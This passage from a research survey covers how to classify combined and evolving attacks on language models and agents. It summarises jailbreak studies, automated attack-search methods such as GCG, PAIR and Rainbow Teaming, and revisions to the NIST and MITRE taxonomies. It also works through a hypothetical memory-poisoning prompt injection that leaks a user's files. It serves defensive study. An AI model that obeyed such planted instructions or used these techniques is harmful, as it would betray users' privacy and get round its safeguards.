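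Jailbreaks may interfere less with the accuracy of more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy Claude models lose when they answer questions inside a jailbreak. It tested 28 jailbreaks, some of which stack several techniques, on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. This is partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't.

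Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. On a weak model, then, each extra technique can make the answer worse even if it helps to get past the safeguards. Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo may overstate this problem for current models. However, Zhu and colleagues measured the quality of answers, not the chance of a refusal, so their accuracy results don't show whether more of the 132 pairs would pass the validity test today.

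### Combined changes to images

Researchers studied similar questions in image classifiers before they turned to chatbots. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two attackers. The first chooses whichever type of change does the most damage to each image. The second mixes two types within a fixed budget, so if it uses a fraction β of the permitted strength on one type, only 1 − β remains for the other. This limit keeps the mixed attack from winning just by changing the image more.

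For some types of change, mixing gains an attacker nothing over using the stronger type alone. A linear classifier, for example, computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x + b, and chooses a class by its sign. Suppose the strongest permitted noise of one type moves the sum by a, and the strongest of another type moves it by c. A mixture with weight β on the first and 1 − β on the second moves the sum by at most βa + (1 − β)c, which is never more than the larger of a and c.

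Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model, an attacker who mixes noise with small rotations and shifts is strictly stronger than one who must choose between them, even against a linear classifier. Intuitively, a partial rotation can be enough to move the most informative feature out of place, which leaves some of the attack budget for noise.

Their experiments on neural networks agreed with the theory. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers they trained to resist both types of change. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

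| Images | Types of change | Accuracy when the attacker chooses one | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two kinds of noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Training against noise and rotation separately still worked much better than training against only one. When the attacker could choose either, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained only against noise was 8.7% accurate, compared with 65.7% after training on both. But this training didn't fully carry over to attacks that mix the two, and it takes more computation with each type of change the defender adds.

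In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on combinations of six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and pixel noise. Their attack applies the changes one after another and searches for the most damaging strength of each, as well as the most damaging order. There are 720 possible orders when an attack uses all six. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10 with all six changes, the order found by the search reduced accuracy significantly more than a random order did for every classifier they tested.

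Training on combinations helped only partly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, five changes without the noise cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 21.1%, compared with 38.9% for the one trained on combinations. Adding noise as the sixth change reduced the ordinary classifier to 0% and the trained one to 11.8%. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 60.0%.

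Adding changes consistently made these image attacks stronger, which was not true of most of the prompt pairs. One reason is that each change had its own budget, so an attack with more parts could alter the image more. The attack also stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier, so a later change could not undo an earlier success. Bugnot and colleagues, by contrast, applied both techniques whether or not the second one helped.

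Even with images, a single part of a combined attack can account for most of the effect. Tramèr and Boneh found that noise alone reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to 0% accuracy. The other five changes might therefore have contributed little to the ordinary ImageNet classifier's fall to 0%.

### What a taxonomy can infer from a list of parts

A list of primitives doesn't predict how strong a composite attack will be. A taxonomy that added up a risk score for each primitive would overrate many pairs that include a fictional story and badly underrate Base64, whose two halves are nearly harmless separately. Recording the order would help, but the same prompt can succeed on one model and fail on another.

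The list can still help identify which protections are relevant and which combinations are worth testing. Parts that exploit different weaknesses are a reasonable place to start, given the results of Wei and colleagues. But any claim about a composite's strength requires testing that composite on a named model and comparing its success rate with those of its parts on the same requests.

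## How do attacks change over time, and how do taxonomies keep up?

Even a careful test of a composite attack goes out of date, because providers update their models and attackers revise their prompts. Taxonomies go out of date too, but some changes affect them much more than others.

### Four kinds of change

An attack can change in its wording, its combination of techniques, its mechanism or its target.

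| What changes | Example | What the taxonomy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Users rewrite a role-play prompt after a provider blocks the original | Usually nothing |
| Combination | An attacker joins a known role-play to a known encoding | A way to record several techniques for one attack |
| Mechanism | Attackers start to spread a request over a whole conversation, as in Crescendo | A new category, and sometimes a new axis |
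| Target | An attacker plants instructions in an AI agent's memory instead of in an email | An entry for the new target, and often new defences |

Rewording an attack mainly causes trouble for defences that look for particular text. The best-known example of a reworded attack is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt in which the user tells the model to play a character with no rules. Users have rewritten it many times, but each version is still a role-play jailbreak. It can be hard to decide whether only the wording has changed. Translating a request, for example, keeps its meaning but exploits a gap in safety training, so a taxonomy based on mechanisms should treat translation as a separate technique.

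New combinations are a problem mainly for taxonomies that give each attack one label, but a new mechanism can be a problem for any taxonomy, because it may fit an old category that leaves out something important. Researchers published the first backdoor in 2017, seven years after Barreno and colleagues extended their scheme. The scheme can classify a backdoor as "causative", because the attacker alters the training data, but none of its three axes covers the trigger, which the attacker supplies after training.

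When the target of an attack changes, the old category may still describe how the attack works but lead defenders to check the wrong place. For example, an instruction hidden in an email and one planted in an agent's memory are both prompt injections. But the agent may reread its memory in later conversations, long after the user has deleted the email, so defenders also have to check what the agent has stored. This matters more as published attacks shift from getting past safety training towards hijacking agents' tools.

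### Why attacks change

Much of the change is a response to defences. When a jailbreak circulates, the provider may block it or train the next model to refuse it, and users then look for a version that still works. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) reports that users post early findings on Reddit, test ideas together in real time on Discord, collect working techniques on GitHub, and spread the popular ones on Twitter. The paper cites earlier research which found that new variants often appear within days of a patch. Its example of a jailbreak moving through these sites is hypothetical.

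The kind of defence probably affects how attacks change. Rewording may be enough if a provider blocks a particular text, but an attacker will probably need a different technique if a model refuses a whole type of attack, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play.

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 jailbreaks. They found 131 groups of related jailbreak prompts, which suggests that many prompts were revisions of others. The users of 28 accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Over the year, sharing moved from online communities towards websites that collect prompts.

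The researchers also tested jailbreaks on six language models, using questions from 13 forbidden areas. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Public prompts therefore didn't always stop working quickly, at least in 2023, and a taxonomy that left out old attacks as obsolete would have missed some of the most effective ones.

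### A more recent snapshot

Gasmi and colleagues built their system, PrompTrend, to monitor online communities continuously. It collected 352 candidate prompts between January and May 2025, of which the software could read 312. The researchers then removed near-duplicates by comparing the prompts' meanings. In this kind of comparison, software represents each prompt as a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

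a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖).

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and the researchers set the threshold for a duplicate at 0.85. Removing the duplicates left 198 of the 312 readable prompts, so more than a third (114) were close copies of others.

That share roughly indicates how much of the apparent variety is rewording or reposting. But prompts with similar meanings don't necessarily use the same mechanism. Two different tricks for getting the same forbidden content might count as duplicates, and one trick applied to two topics might count as two prompts.

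The researchers next applied 71 transformations to the prompts, including encodings, paraphrases and emotional appeals, and sent the results to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. About 2.0% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 44.9% of answers were ambiguous or only partly complied. Emotional manipulation succeeded most often, at 4.9%, compared with 2.7% for Base64. Only 12 of the 71 succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models.

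The paper reports 199,368 tests, but 198 prompts, 71 transformations and nine models should give about 126,500. The paper attributes the extra tests to retries. However, 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, so the researchers probably tested all 312 readable prompts, including duplicates. If so, prompts that people had copied often counted several times in the success rates.

The study can show which prompts people were sharing in early 2025, but not how long they lasted or what replaced them. Gasmi and colleagues designed the system to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but they haven't yet reported any results from these retests. Their risk score is meant to rise by 5 to 15 points when several variants of a prompt appear, and to fall by 5 to 20 points when a provider responds effectively. The initial scores used only harm, sophistication and community adoption, so the study doesn't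 test how well the score tracks change.

Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that Base64 succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4. In PrompTrend, it succeeded 4.3% of the time on a model the paper calls GPT-4. The requests, the judging and possibly the model version differed, so the drop can't be attributed to patches alone. Still, a taxonomy that gave Base64 a fixed success rate would mislead anyone who used it two years later.

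### Programs that search for attacks

Attackers and testers can also leave the revising to a program. Most such programs repeat a loop:

1. Propose an attack.
2. Test it on the target model.
3. Score the answer.
4. Keep the attack if it scores well.
5. Vary what was kept, and test again.

An early example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a string of text to a request and improves the string piece by piece. It uses the gradients of an openly available model to find promising replacements, tests a batch of them, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The finished string often looks like nonsense, which Gasmi and colleagues note could make it easier to detect.

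In the same year, Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Instead of gradients, PAIR uses a second language model, which reads the target's last answer and the score that answer received, then revises the prompt. PAIR needs only query access and often succeeds within twenty queries. Its prompts are ordinary sentences, so they look more like the ones people write.

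AutoDAN-Turbo, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), builds a library of attack strategies that it reuses across requests. When a new prompt scores higher than an earlier one, a language model compares the two, describes the strategy behind the improvement and adds it to the library. On later attempts, the program looks up strategies that worked after similar answers, and the attacker model can use or combine them. People can also add their own strategies.

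Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), keeps a grid of attacks. One axis lists types of harm and the other lists styles of attack, such as role-play or misspelling. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that pair. The program takes a prompt from the grid, rewrites it to suit a chosen cell, and replaces the prompt already there if a judge model selects the new one. The grid is meant to keep the search from producing many versions of an attack on one weakness, a common failure of automated methods. Gasmi and colleagues mention a successor, RainbowPlus, that can keep more than one prompt in a cell.

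The two stores create different problems for a taxonomy. The grid in Rainbow Teaming is a small taxonomy with two axes, so every prompt in it has two labels. But the program can't add a row for a style that nobody listed. If it finds a prompt that uses a new mechanism, it will file the prompt in whichever cell it was trying to fill, under a label that doesn't describe the mechanism.

AutoDAN-Turbo can add new entries to its library, but they are not guaranteed to be distinct. Two entries might describe the same strategy in different words, and two runs might give the same strategy different names. The library would then fail to meet Howard's criteria of mutually exclusive categories and repeatable classification. Someone would still have to compare the entries and decide which ones describe new strategies.

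The strings GCG finds have no obvious technique in them. A taxonomy can file them all under "optimised string", and that category will still fit any new strings the program produces. However, the label only describes how the attacker found the attack. To fix the weakness itself, a defender would also need to know why the model complied.

### Editions of the NIST taxonomy

Maintainers revise their taxonomies in response to new attacks, so the revision histories give some evidence about which parts of a taxonomy last and which have to change.

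NIST (2019) published a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in October 2019, covering security problems in the training and testing phases. It was still a draft in March 2023, when NIST declared it obsolete and replaced it with the first draft of AI 100-2. By then, ChatGPT had come out and jailbreaking had become popular.

Vassilev and colleagues completed the first full edition of their NIST report in January 2024, with generative models and chatbots among its keywords. The second edition followed 14 months later, in March 2025. A draft of the next came out about 20 months after that, on November 9, 2026, and NIST is taking comments on it until December 18. NIST had planned to update the report every year, so it has fallen behind schedule while attacks on agents were developing quickly. Small corrections can also take a long time. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error in the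 March edition but left it for a future update.

The new draft concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one (NIST, 2026). To cover this new target, NIST added to its list of attacks but kept the same five main questions, or axes, as in January 2024.

This fits the idea that a taxonomy's axes last longer than its categories. The question "What can the attacker control?" made sense for spam filters and still makes sense for agents, although the answers now include documents that an agent reads. But stable axes can still be inadequate. NIST's five questions, for example, leave nowhere to record that one attack was derived from another.

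Some revisions are unrelated to changes in attacks. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces the new term to an executive order of September 2026 that requires federal agencies to use it. The draft also has a new report number, SP 2400-102. Anyone who keeps records under the old name and number will have to link them to the new ones, even where the attack is the same.

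### How MITRE ATLAS has grown

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs ATLAS, publishes smaller updates much more often. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different points in an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data. The release notes for its launch, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), and for version 5.0.0, MITRE's *Updates* (2025), give these counts:

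| | June 2021 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 |

The total number of techniques and sub-techniques grew from 47 to 112, while the number of tactics barely changed. As with NIST's questions, the broad categories changed less than the entries within them.

MITRE (2026) again lists 16 tactics in the ATLAS data file for July 2026, but four of them have creation dates between October 2023 and October 2025: privilege escalation, credential access, command and control, and lateral movement. All four come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which supplied 14 of the 16 tactics at ATLAS's launch. MITRE therefore probably dropped these four early on and later brought them back. In the entry for lateral movement, which means moving from one part of a system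 to another, MITRE notes that AI agents often have more permissions than ordinary users. This suggests that agents made an old category relevant again.

The September 2025 update also shows how a new target changes the list. Of its 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, 11 refer to AI agents. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and using its tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed an existing technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Plugins were an earlier way to connect language models to other software, so the old name tied the category to one product feature.

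The growth of ATLAS depends partly on how many people contribute, so it doesn't measure growth in attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that began in 2024 and ended its latest phase in April 2026. Sixteen organisations took part, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. The project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and made it easier for outsiders to propose new entries. Some of the new techniques may have existed for years before anyone submitted them.

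The same project moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Before that, MITRE listed 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months. The team also began publishing rapid reports on major incidents, so defenders get some guidance before the next full revision.

Frequent releases create a risk of adding techniques that never matter outside a laboratory. MITRE dealt with this in September 2025 by adding a "technique maturity" field, which has three values:

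- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

This field lets MITRE list a new mechanism early and update the evidence later without moving the technique to another category. A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different values. In the July 2026 data, MITRE rates acquiring public AI artifacts as realized, but rates the sub-technique of acquiring datasets only as demonstrated. Users can filter the list by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones.

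The maturity field records the best evidence so far that a technique has worked. By definition, a technique that attackers have used in a real incident stays "realized" even if every provider later fixes the weakness. A defender who wants to know whether it still works needs a recent test.

### Splitting a category in ATT&CK

Adding techniques to a taxonomy doesn't change its existing categories. In April 2026, MITRE made a much more disruptive change to ATT&CK by splitting one of its tactics in two. ATT&CK mostly covers conventional attacks, but many companies have built their security software around it, so the effects of the split are unusually easy to see.

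According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of ATT&CK replaced the Defense Evasion tactic, which covered both hiding from security tools and disabling them, with Stealth and Defense Impairment. This raised the number of tactics for company networks from the 14 recorded in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) to 15. The distinction is useful because the two behaviours leave different traces. When an attacker hides, the tools keep running but detect nothing, whereas disabling a tool may leave a gap in the logs.

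The new categories still overlap. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that the split depends on the attacker's intent, and that some techniques appear under both tactics because real actions aren't always clear-cut. Version 19 also added techniques for querying public AI services and for generating content. The content technique applies whether a person or an AI does the work, and Positive Technologies says that MITRE classifies the behaviour, not the tool. A category defined this way doesn't need revising each time attackers adopt a new model.

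### What a revision costs

Security teams use ATT&CK to label detection rules, which raise an alert when network activity matches a pattern. When a category changes, someone has to relabel the rules. Sumo Logic's *June 4th, 2026* (2026), a list of changes to the company's monitoring software, includes new labels for 89 rules, released a little over five weeks after ATT&CK version 19.

Companies that write their own rules have to do some of this work themselves. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains the process for users of another monitoring product. The software updates the rules that Elastic supplies and flags outdated labels on the others, but users must relabel their own rules by hand. When they create or edit a rule, they can choose only from the version 19 categories.

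Some of the relabelling is simple. Version 19 merged three older entries about impairing defences into one new technique, T1685, so any rule with one of the old identifiers gets the new one. MITRE published a machine-readable table that matches old identifiers to new ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* also compares the two versions technique by technique.

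A split is harder, because one old label can correspond to two new ones. If a rule also names a technique that belongs to only one of the new tactics, that technique determines the new label. Otherwise, the user has to work out whether the rule detects hiding or disabling. Elastic adds that some rules belong under other tactics. The record of an old incident may not contain enough detail to decide.

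MITRE also gave Stealth the identifier that Defense Evasion used to have, TA0005. In Elastic's software, each alert keeps the label it had when it was created, so a search for TA0005 can return old alerts about both hiding and disabling, along with new alerts about hiding only. Suppose a company gets 60 alerts a month about hiding and 40 about disabling. Once it has relabelled its rules, its monthly count for TA0005 will fall from 100 to 60, even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed. Searching for both identifiers fixes the total, but it doesn't separate the older alerts into hiding and disabling.

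Giving each new tactic a new identifier would have avoided confusion between old and new meanings, although users would still have had to update their rules. Reusing TA0005 also affects taxonomies that refer to ATT&CK. In July 2026, MITRE's ATLAS still had a Defense Evasion tactic linked to TA0005. The link now leads to Stealth, which happens to fit because the ATLAS tactic covers avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. If the tactic had also covered disabling that software, the link would have been misleading.

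By contrast, additions make little work for users. Elastic tells users that they don't need to relabel anything for the techniques that are new in version 19. This suggests that maintainers should add entries often but split, merge or rename them rarely. ATLAS's monthly releases should cause little trouble as long as they consist mostly of additions. MITRE's *Version History* shows a major version of ATT&CK about every six months.

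Keeping retired entries also helps. ATT&CK's release notes use "revoked" for an entry that another replaces and "deprecated" for one with no replacement. A reader who finds either in an old record can still look up what it meant. Sometimes a retired entry becomes useful again. In October 2026, version 20 restored a technique for delivering malicious phone apps that, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), had last appeared in version 11.

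## What would a taxonomy of combined and changing attacks have to record?

Attacks on ordinary computers combined several techniques long before attacks on language models did. The Code Red worm of 2001 used a programming error called a buffer overflow to break into web servers, spread from them to others, and flooded a government website with traffic. Security researchers call this a "blended" attack. A 2003 post on a mailing list of the standards body OASIS points out that Code Red fits more than one category, and suggests either listing every category that applies or classifying the worm by its entry point, the buffer overflow. Classifying by entry point records only how an attack begins, and Jain and colleagues' primary-objective rule records only its goal, so neither records the steps in between.

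Hunt and Hansman classified attacks on four separate dimensions instead of giving each attack one label. Simmons, Ellis and colleagues, in *AVOIDIT*, another taxonomy of computer attacks, list the dimensions as the attack's way in (its "vector"), its target, the vulnerability it exploits, and its payload or effects. An analyst can change the entry for one dimension without changing the others. But Hunt and Hansman acknowledged that blended attacks needed more work. A blended attack may have several ways in and several targets, and four entries for the whole attack don't show which way in goes with which target. Similarly, if a record lists three techniques and three defences without linking them, there are 3! = 6 ways to pair each technique with a different defence. The record therefore needs separate entries for each part of the attack.

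### Nine requirements

A taxonomy of combined and changing attacks would need:

1. a stated unit of classification, such as a technique, a prompt, an attack chain or an incident;
2. a separate entry for each part of an attack;
3. the order of the parts, and which parts depend on which;
4. the channel, defence layer and effect of each part;
5. a rule for when two attacks count as the same;
6. lineage, meaning the earlier attacks from which a new one was derived;
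7. stable identifiers, with versions and dates;
8. a place for attacks that don't fit yet;
9. definitions clear enough for independent coders (the people who classify the attacks) to agree.

A taxonomy first has to specify what it counts as one unit, because every count depends on it. Howard and Longstaff treat events, attacks and incidents as separate units. An event is an action against a target, and an incident can include many attacks. If someone puts the same malicious instruction on 40 web pages and three AI agents obey it, analysts could count one prompt, 40 planted pages or three successful attacks. A reported rise in prompt injections means little unless readers know which of these went up.

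Mixing up the units can also mislead defenders. G DATA's *Malware family naming hell* describes how people confused the malicious program Gootkit with its loader, a separate program that installs it. The loader also installs other malware, so finding it doesn't prove that Gootkit is present.

### A formal record

A compact record of an attack A could have five components:

A = (S, <, λ, g, P)

- S is the set of steps.
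- < is a partial order on the steps, where s < t means that step t depends on step s. The order is "partial" because some pairs of steps don't depend on each other.
- λ gives each step four labels: its technique, channel, defence layer and intended effect.
- g is the attacker's goal.
- P is the set of parent attacks, which may be empty.

The identifier, version, dates and test results go alongside these components. Computer security has a precedent for this kind of structure. Van Heerden (2014) described network attacks as stories in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. He built the ontology from a taxonomy and a model of how attacks unfold over time.

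In a hypothetical case, an attacker wants an AI agent to send its user's private files to an outside address. The attacker writes an instruction to do this in a less common language, adds a false claim that it comes from the agent's operator, and hides the text in a web page. The agent reads the page during an ordinary task and saves the instruction in its memory. A week later, in a new conversation, the agent recalls the instruction and sends the files.

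| Step | Technique | Channel | Defence layer | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Translation | Web page | Input filter | The filter doesn't recognise the instruction |
| s₂ | False authority | Web page | Separation of data from instructions | The agent treats the text as a genuine instruction |
| s₃ | Hidden text | Web page | Human review | Visitors to the page don't notice the instruction |
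| s₄ | Reading by the agent | Web page | None | The instruction reaches the agent |
| s₅ | Memory poisoning | Agent's memory | Checks on what the agent stores | The instruction outlasts the conversation |
| s₆ | Delayed tool use | Agent's file-sharing tool | Limits on the agent's tools | The files reach the attacker |

The goal g is a privacy breach. The attack's two parents in P are an earlier attack that planted a plain English instruction in an agent's memory and a jailbreak that combined translation with false authority.

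The dependencies are s₁ < s₃, s₂ < s₃ and s₃ < s₄ < s₅ < s₆. Steps s₁ and s₂ have no fixed order because the attacker can write the false claim before or after translating the instruction. If the taxonomy required a numbered sequence, two people could record the same attack differently, and four independent steps could be recorded in 24 ways. If the attacker translated the claim along with the instruction, the attacker would have to write the claim first, and the record would also need s₂ < s₁.

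A partial order doesn't show how much time passes between steps, so the details of s₆ should include the week's delay. By then the user may have forgotten the web page, and the company may have deleted the logs that would connect the page to the leak. The record also covers only what the attacker did. Showing what else the attacker could have done would require an attack graph.

The defence layer for s₄ is "none" because reading web pages is part of the agent's job. Jones and colleagues' attack also had a step that no protection would be expected to stop. The steps other than s₄ involve five different protections, which fits the claim by Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, that no single defence covers every layer of an agent. They divide agents into perceptual, cognitive and executive layers and argue that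 a failure can spread from one layer to the next. However, their experiments covered only image classifiers, and they present their account of the higher layers as a conceptual risk assessment.

### Which of the older criteria still apply?

Howard's criterion of mutually exclusive categories still works for the individual steps of an attack, with each step assigned exactly one technique. If a step seems to need two, the coder should split it whenever the attacker could change one part without changing the other. Translation and false authority are separate steps for this reason.

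Whole attacks can't each fit only one category if the categories are properties such as "uses translation" and "uses memory", since the invented attack has both. Simmons and colleagues run into this problem because they require each attack to fit only one category, but also say that an attack may use several vectors and label its vulnerabilities in a tree. The two positions are compatible only if the requirement applies to the labels within the tree.

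A taxonomy should still be exhaustive, but in a weaker sense. Nobody can list every future technique, but an "unclassified" entry can hold any attack that doesn't fit elsewhere until someone works out what is new about it. Repeatability matters more as a record gains entries.

### When are two attacks the same?

One possible rule is that two records describe the same attack if their goals match and their steps can be paired so that the labels and dependencies match too. Two small changes to the invented case show how the rule works.

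First, suppose the attacker translates the instruction into a different language. The technique is still translation, and every other label stays the same, so this is a new variant of the same attack. It may work better or worse, because the filter might recognise one language and not the other. That result belongs in the test records, along with the name of the model and the date. The effect label has to give the *intended* effect, because if it recorded whether the step had succeeded, the attack would be classified as a different one each time a provider improved its filter.

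If the attacker keeps the original language but sends the text in an email, the channel changes for the first four steps, so the rule counts this as a new attack. A company whose agent reads email but never browses the web would want to know the difference, because only the email attack can reach it. But a developer improving the agent's memory checks has no reason to separate the two, since the memory step is identical.

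Both views are reasonable, so the taxonomy needs more than one level of sameness:

| Level | What has to match | New language | New entry channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Techniques, dependencies and goal | Same | Same |
| Attack | All of these, plus channels, defence layers and intended effects | Same | Different |
| Variant | All of these, plus wording and settings | Different | Different |

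Parents don't count towards sameness at any level, because two attackers can invent the same attack independently.

Antivirus researchers faced the same question with malware (malicious software such as viruses). In 1991, an informal group of them called CARO created a naming scheme that sorts malware into families and variants. In the name MyDoom.D, for example, "MyDoom" is the family and "D" is the variant. Vesselin Bontchev, one of the scheme's creators, explains that it groups programs with similar code because they usually need similar methods of detection and removal. A different payload or trigger date doesn't by itself create a new family.

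Under CARO's rules, analysts must decrypt or unpack a program before comparing it with another. They then measure what share of the short stretches of code in each program also appears in the other. Two programs count as related if the average share exceeds a limit, usually 50–60%. The average for unrelated programs is usually 5% or less.

The equivalent for prompts would be to decode or translate them before comparing them. This would help to find rewordings, but in the invented case translation is also one of the ways the attacker gets past a defence, so the record has to keep it as a step. CARO once had a place in its names for the tools used to pack a program, but removed it because nobody used it. A longer record for AI attacks could have the same problem if it adds fields that people won't fill in.

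Families based on similarity can also drift. CARO puts two programs in one family if each is related to a member of that family, even if the two have little in common. Suppose each new version keeps 70% of the previous version's code, and the lost code never returns. Every version is related to the one before it, but the sixth shares only about 17% (0.7⁵) of its code with the first. G DATA's *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019) states that there is no clear line between a new family and another variant of an old one.

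Grouping attacks by matching labels avoids drift, because if attack A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C. But a single changed label separates two attacks, however similar they are otherwise. Recording their lineage can keep them connected.

### Recording where an attack came from

Malware names don't reliably show which variant descended from which. The CARO naming scheme assigns variant letters in order of discovery, so MyDoom.D is not necessarily a descendant of MyDoom.C. The scheme makes a partial exception for a virus that accidentally loses components when it copies itself. The reduced version of Foo.A is called Foo.A1. But Foo.B might also lose components and become the same program, which would still be called Foo.A1, so the name would suggest only one of the two possible parents.

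Malware can also have several parents. Maggi, Bellini and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Non-trivial Malware Naming Inconsistencies*, explain that early viruses tended to form small trees of descendants, but that malware authors later began using kits and borrowing or stealing each other's code. A tree gives each program one parent, so it can't represent this mixed ancestry. Combined prompts also have mixed ancestry, which is why P is a set.

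Family trees can still show which methods recur across attacks. The thesis *A genealogical approach to building a denial of service attack taxonomy* studies attacks that make a computer service unavailable. It argues that many of the basic methods stayed the same or changed only slightly as the attacks grew more complex, and that trees reveal this better than isolated records do. With a parent link, a company that has already fixed the memory weakness behind one of the invented attack's parents would know to test whether the same fix stops the new attack.

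The thesis also suggests that attack histories could help predict some future attacks. To test this stronger claim, researchers would need to make predictions before the new attacks appeared.

A taxonomy should record the evidence for each parent link. Programs such as AutoDAN-Turbo and Rainbow Teaming build new attacks from stored ones, so they could log the parents automatically. For prompts that people share online, researchers usually have to infer descent from similar wording. But similarity can't show which prompt came first, or whether both came from a third. The date of discovery helps only a little, because an attacker may use a prompt privately for months before anyone else sees it.

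### Names that keep their meaning

Bontchev describes a user whose antivirus programs reported the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought she had five viruses, and when she removed one and the other four disappeared, she concluded that they had gone into hiding.

A standard format for names doesn't solve this. Bontchev points out that one antivirus product could call a virus MyDoom.BQ and another MyDoom.ED, and both names would follow CARO's rules. The rules specify how to construct a name, but someone still has to decide which name a particular virus gets. Microsoft's *Malware naming* shows that the company still uses the CARO format, so the format has lasted much better than the hope that everyone would use the same names.

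In 2005, MITRE tried to provide common identifiers for malware through its Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative. *Malware naming approaches* lists reducing public confusion during outbreaks among CME's goals. In *No Solution at Hand for the Malware Naming Mess*, Seltzer (2005) notes that people often can't tell during an outbreak whether they are dealing with a new variant or a completely new worm. Assigning an identifier doesn't answer that question, because the people assigning it must first decide what counts as the same threat. Maggi and colleagues say that CME's approach of linking different samples to one threat proved unfeasible.

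Even an agreed name can change its meaning. According to G DATA, Nemucod originally named one malware family, but people later used it for a whole class of malicious downloaders. A search for the name would then return records of both. Permanent numbers are safer if maintainers never reuse them the way MITRE reused TA0005. Bontchev objects that numbers tell people almost nothing about the malware and are easy to misremember. An attack record should therefore have both a permanent number and a readable name. If the definition changes, maintainers should give it a new version number and keep the old definition available.

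Sharing records is difficult because the people who name attacks need examples to compare. Bontchev considers a central reference collection of malware but worries about who could safely have access to it. A collection of working jailbreaks would raise the same concern. The formal record partly avoids this problem because it can list an attack's techniques and dependencies without including its text.

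Organisations could also exchange a hash of the text, which is a short code computed from it. Matching hashes would show that two organisations almost certainly have the same text, without either revealing it. But changing one character normally changes the whole hash, so hashes can't identify reworded copies.

### Attacks that don't fit yet

CARO allows temporary names for viruses that nobody has analysed properly. The name is an underscore followed by the number of bytes the virus adds to a file, such as _1234. Bontchev says analysts should replace these names as soon as possible. These names differ from a permanent "mixed" category because everyone knows they mark unfinished work.

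CARO also created catch-all families for very simple viruses, including one called "Trivial". Their members share a few properties but not necessarily any code, so knowing that a virus belongs to one of these families helps much less in removing it. Catch-all families save work when the attacks in them don't matter much, but they would be a poor choice for an unexplained attack that succeeds often.

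An attack record needs the same flexibility for individual entries. "None", "unknown" and "other" have different meanings, and a blank wouldn't show which one applies. In the invented case, the defence layer for s₄ is "none". If investigators couldn't tell how the agent had saved the instruction, they would enter "unknown" as the technique for s₅. If they could describe the technique but had no category for it, they would enter "other", with a description and a review date.

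### Detail against agreement

The invented record has 24 labels, four for each of six steps. If two people agree on each label 90% of the time, the chance that they produce identical sets is only about 8% (0.9²⁴), compared with the 66% calculated earlier for four questions. They might also disagree about the number of steps, the dependencies or the goal. Complete agreement is therefore too strict a test of a detailed record, and measuring agreement separately for each kind of label is more informative.

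Some disagreements come from the definitions. CARO has no category for worms because antivirus researchers had at least three fundamentally different definitions of the word. Another of its rules helps people agree by discarding information. A program that is both a virus and a "dropper" (a program that releases other malware) counts only as a virus, because CARO ranks viruses as worse.

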